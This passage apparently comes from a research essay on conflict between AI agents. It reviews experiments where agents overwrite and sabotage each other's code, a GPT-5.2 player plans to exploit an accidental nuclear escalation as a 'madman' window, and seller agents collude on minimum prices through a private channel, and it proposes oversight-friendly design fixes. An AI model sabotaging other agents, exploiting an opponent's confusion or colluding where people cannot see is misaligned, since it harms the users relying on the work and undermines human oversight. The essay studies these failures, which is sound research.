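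The agents in each episode were identical copies, which may have influenced both the feuds and the truces. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Copies that think alike may all turn to sabotage at the same time, and may also be unusually willing to accept one another's peace proposals. The 98 per cent figure might not hold for a group with agents from several developers.

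Agents can share a codebase without starting such a feud. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that shared a codebase and a goal and worked without active human supervision. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. Their task was different, though, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

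A controlled test would vary both the instructions and what the agents know:

| | Agents know about each other's tasks | Agents don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Same target language | Baseline for ordinary friction | Suspicion without a real conflict |
| Different target languages | A real conflict without a misunderstanding | Anthropic's experiment |

Anthropic reports only the last of these four conditions, so nobody can tell from its results how much of the sabotage came from the false belief and how much from the incompatible tasks. It also reports no condition that changes only the quality of the channel. A tester could measure the effect of channel quality by repeating the last condition while delaying or dropping some of the commit messages.

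### A security dilemma with a message log

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether a communication channel reduces conflict between language models that know about each other. In each period, two agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing. The game ended after any attack or after ten periods, but the agents did not know about the ten-period limit. The outcomes ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking as defection. Chupilkin ran 20 games in each condition with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

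| Condition | Games that ended in conflict |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% |
| Two agents with a public message log | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |

Chupilkin attributes the effect of the log to signalling and reciprocity. But the agents couldn't read each other's messages until the second period, and nearly all the conflicts in the first two conditions started in the first period. The averages imply that only about one in each condition began later. So what the agents read in the log can't explain most of the difference. They may have held back because they expected to talk, or because they knew the other agent would read what they were writing.

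Conflict was more common with three agents, partly because there was one more agent that might attack. None of these conditions included accidents or damaged messages, so the experiment can't show how reliable a log has to be.

### Accidents in a simulated nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the closest independent test of misread accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither saw the other's announcement or action until the turn was over.

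Once a player chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace its action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only that player learned that the change was an accident. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games.

The instructions prompted players to consider telling their opponent about an accident, but no player explicitly said that an escalation had been unintended. Some players planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, a GPT-5.2 player wrote that it had gained a "madman" window because its opponent might now think it unpredictable.

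Payne reports that opponents mistook accidents for deliberate aggression, and compares this to the human tendency, mentioned earlier, to blame character. He quotes examples but doesn't report how often this happened. Based on his figures, assuming intent often seems reasonable. Players clearly exceeded what they had announced in roughly 105 of about 650 actions, and even if these included all 46 accidents, more than half of these actions were deliberate.

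Payne's measure of deception has a related problem. In at least one case, he compares a player's announcement with the action after an accident changed it, which makes the accident look like a lie. GPT-5.2 announced and chose the same level of nuclear attack, 725 on Payne's scale, but the record of that turn shows an action of 1,000. Recording players' choices separately, as recommended earlier, would avoid this.

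The players' silence also makes sense in a game where one side's gain was always the other's loss, because an opponent had little reason to believe an excuse. Agents with compatible goals might be more willing to admit accidents.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. It adds that two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents that ended the game before the player could explain anything. Payne also ran no matching games without accidents, so his results can't show how much accidents increased escalation. The study had not been peer reviewed when Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* covered it.

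With only 21 games, chance may account for some of the differences between models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice on nuclear policy. They put each question to each model five times, changing the order of the answer options each time. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. These were single questions without an opponent or accidents, but the inconsistency is another reason to repeat each test many times.

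Time limits may matter too. In Payne's games without a deadline, the median of the highest level GPT-5.2 reached was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward). With a deadline, it was 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning). The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. A tester repeating Anthropic's experiment could test the effect of a deadline alone by telling some agents they have 30 minutes and others they have a week.

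### Design choices

The simplest precaution is to tell each agent which others are working on the same system and what their tasks are. In the worked example, adding the possibility that the other agent was a colleague reduced South's belief that it was a saboteur from 97 to 17 per cent. None of these studies tested disclosure between agents with incompatible tasks. Disclosure could backfire, because an agent that learns early that two rivals want the same machine may lock them out before they start.

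There is more evidence that a shared record helps, though none of it is conclusive. Many of Anthropic's agents used one to end their conflict, and Chupilkin's agents had fewer conflicts when they had a log. But in Anthropic's tests of up to 80 agents building a game together, the older models coordinated badly even with a forum and shared code. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. The designer should prevent agents from altering old entries or signing entries in another agent's name.

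A channel that helps agents resolve conflicts can also help them collude. When Anthropic had competing sellers maximise their own profits, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers without one still matched each other's prices through the public listings. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) describes this as a tension between preventing conflict and preventing collusion. People should therefore be able to read whatever the agents write to each other.

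Anderson also warns that more aggressive training could make agents push so hard to complete their tasks that small mistakes in their instructions lead to conflict. In system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, the only tests he found for such problems were some basic tests of ability for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses.

Limiting what agents can do to one another would reduce the advantage of striking first. In at least one of Anthropic's episodes, an agent had full control of the shared machine and could have cut off the others. A designer could withhold that power, keep a backup of every version, and let each agent finish its work in a separate copy. The users could then compare three working programs and choose one. Anthropic didn't report a condition with such limits. If the agents still had to share one live version,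 preventing them from locking each other out might just prolong the conflict.

The designer should also decide in advance when agents must stop and call a human. For example, agents could pause after two newly installed versions in a row have disappeared. With the figures from South's example, a technical fault would trigger this pause 1 per cent of the time, and a colleague with different instructions 81 per cent of the time. Many of Anthropic's agents asked for a human without such a rule, but usually after the damage had begun. Anthropic doesn't report what happens when a human answers.

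The human who resolves the conflict needs authority over all the conflicting requests. A user who asked for Rust can explain that request but can't cancel someone else's request for Go. Until someone with that authority responds, the agents can reasonably agree to stop replacing one another's work, but they should leave the choice of language to the people who made the requests.
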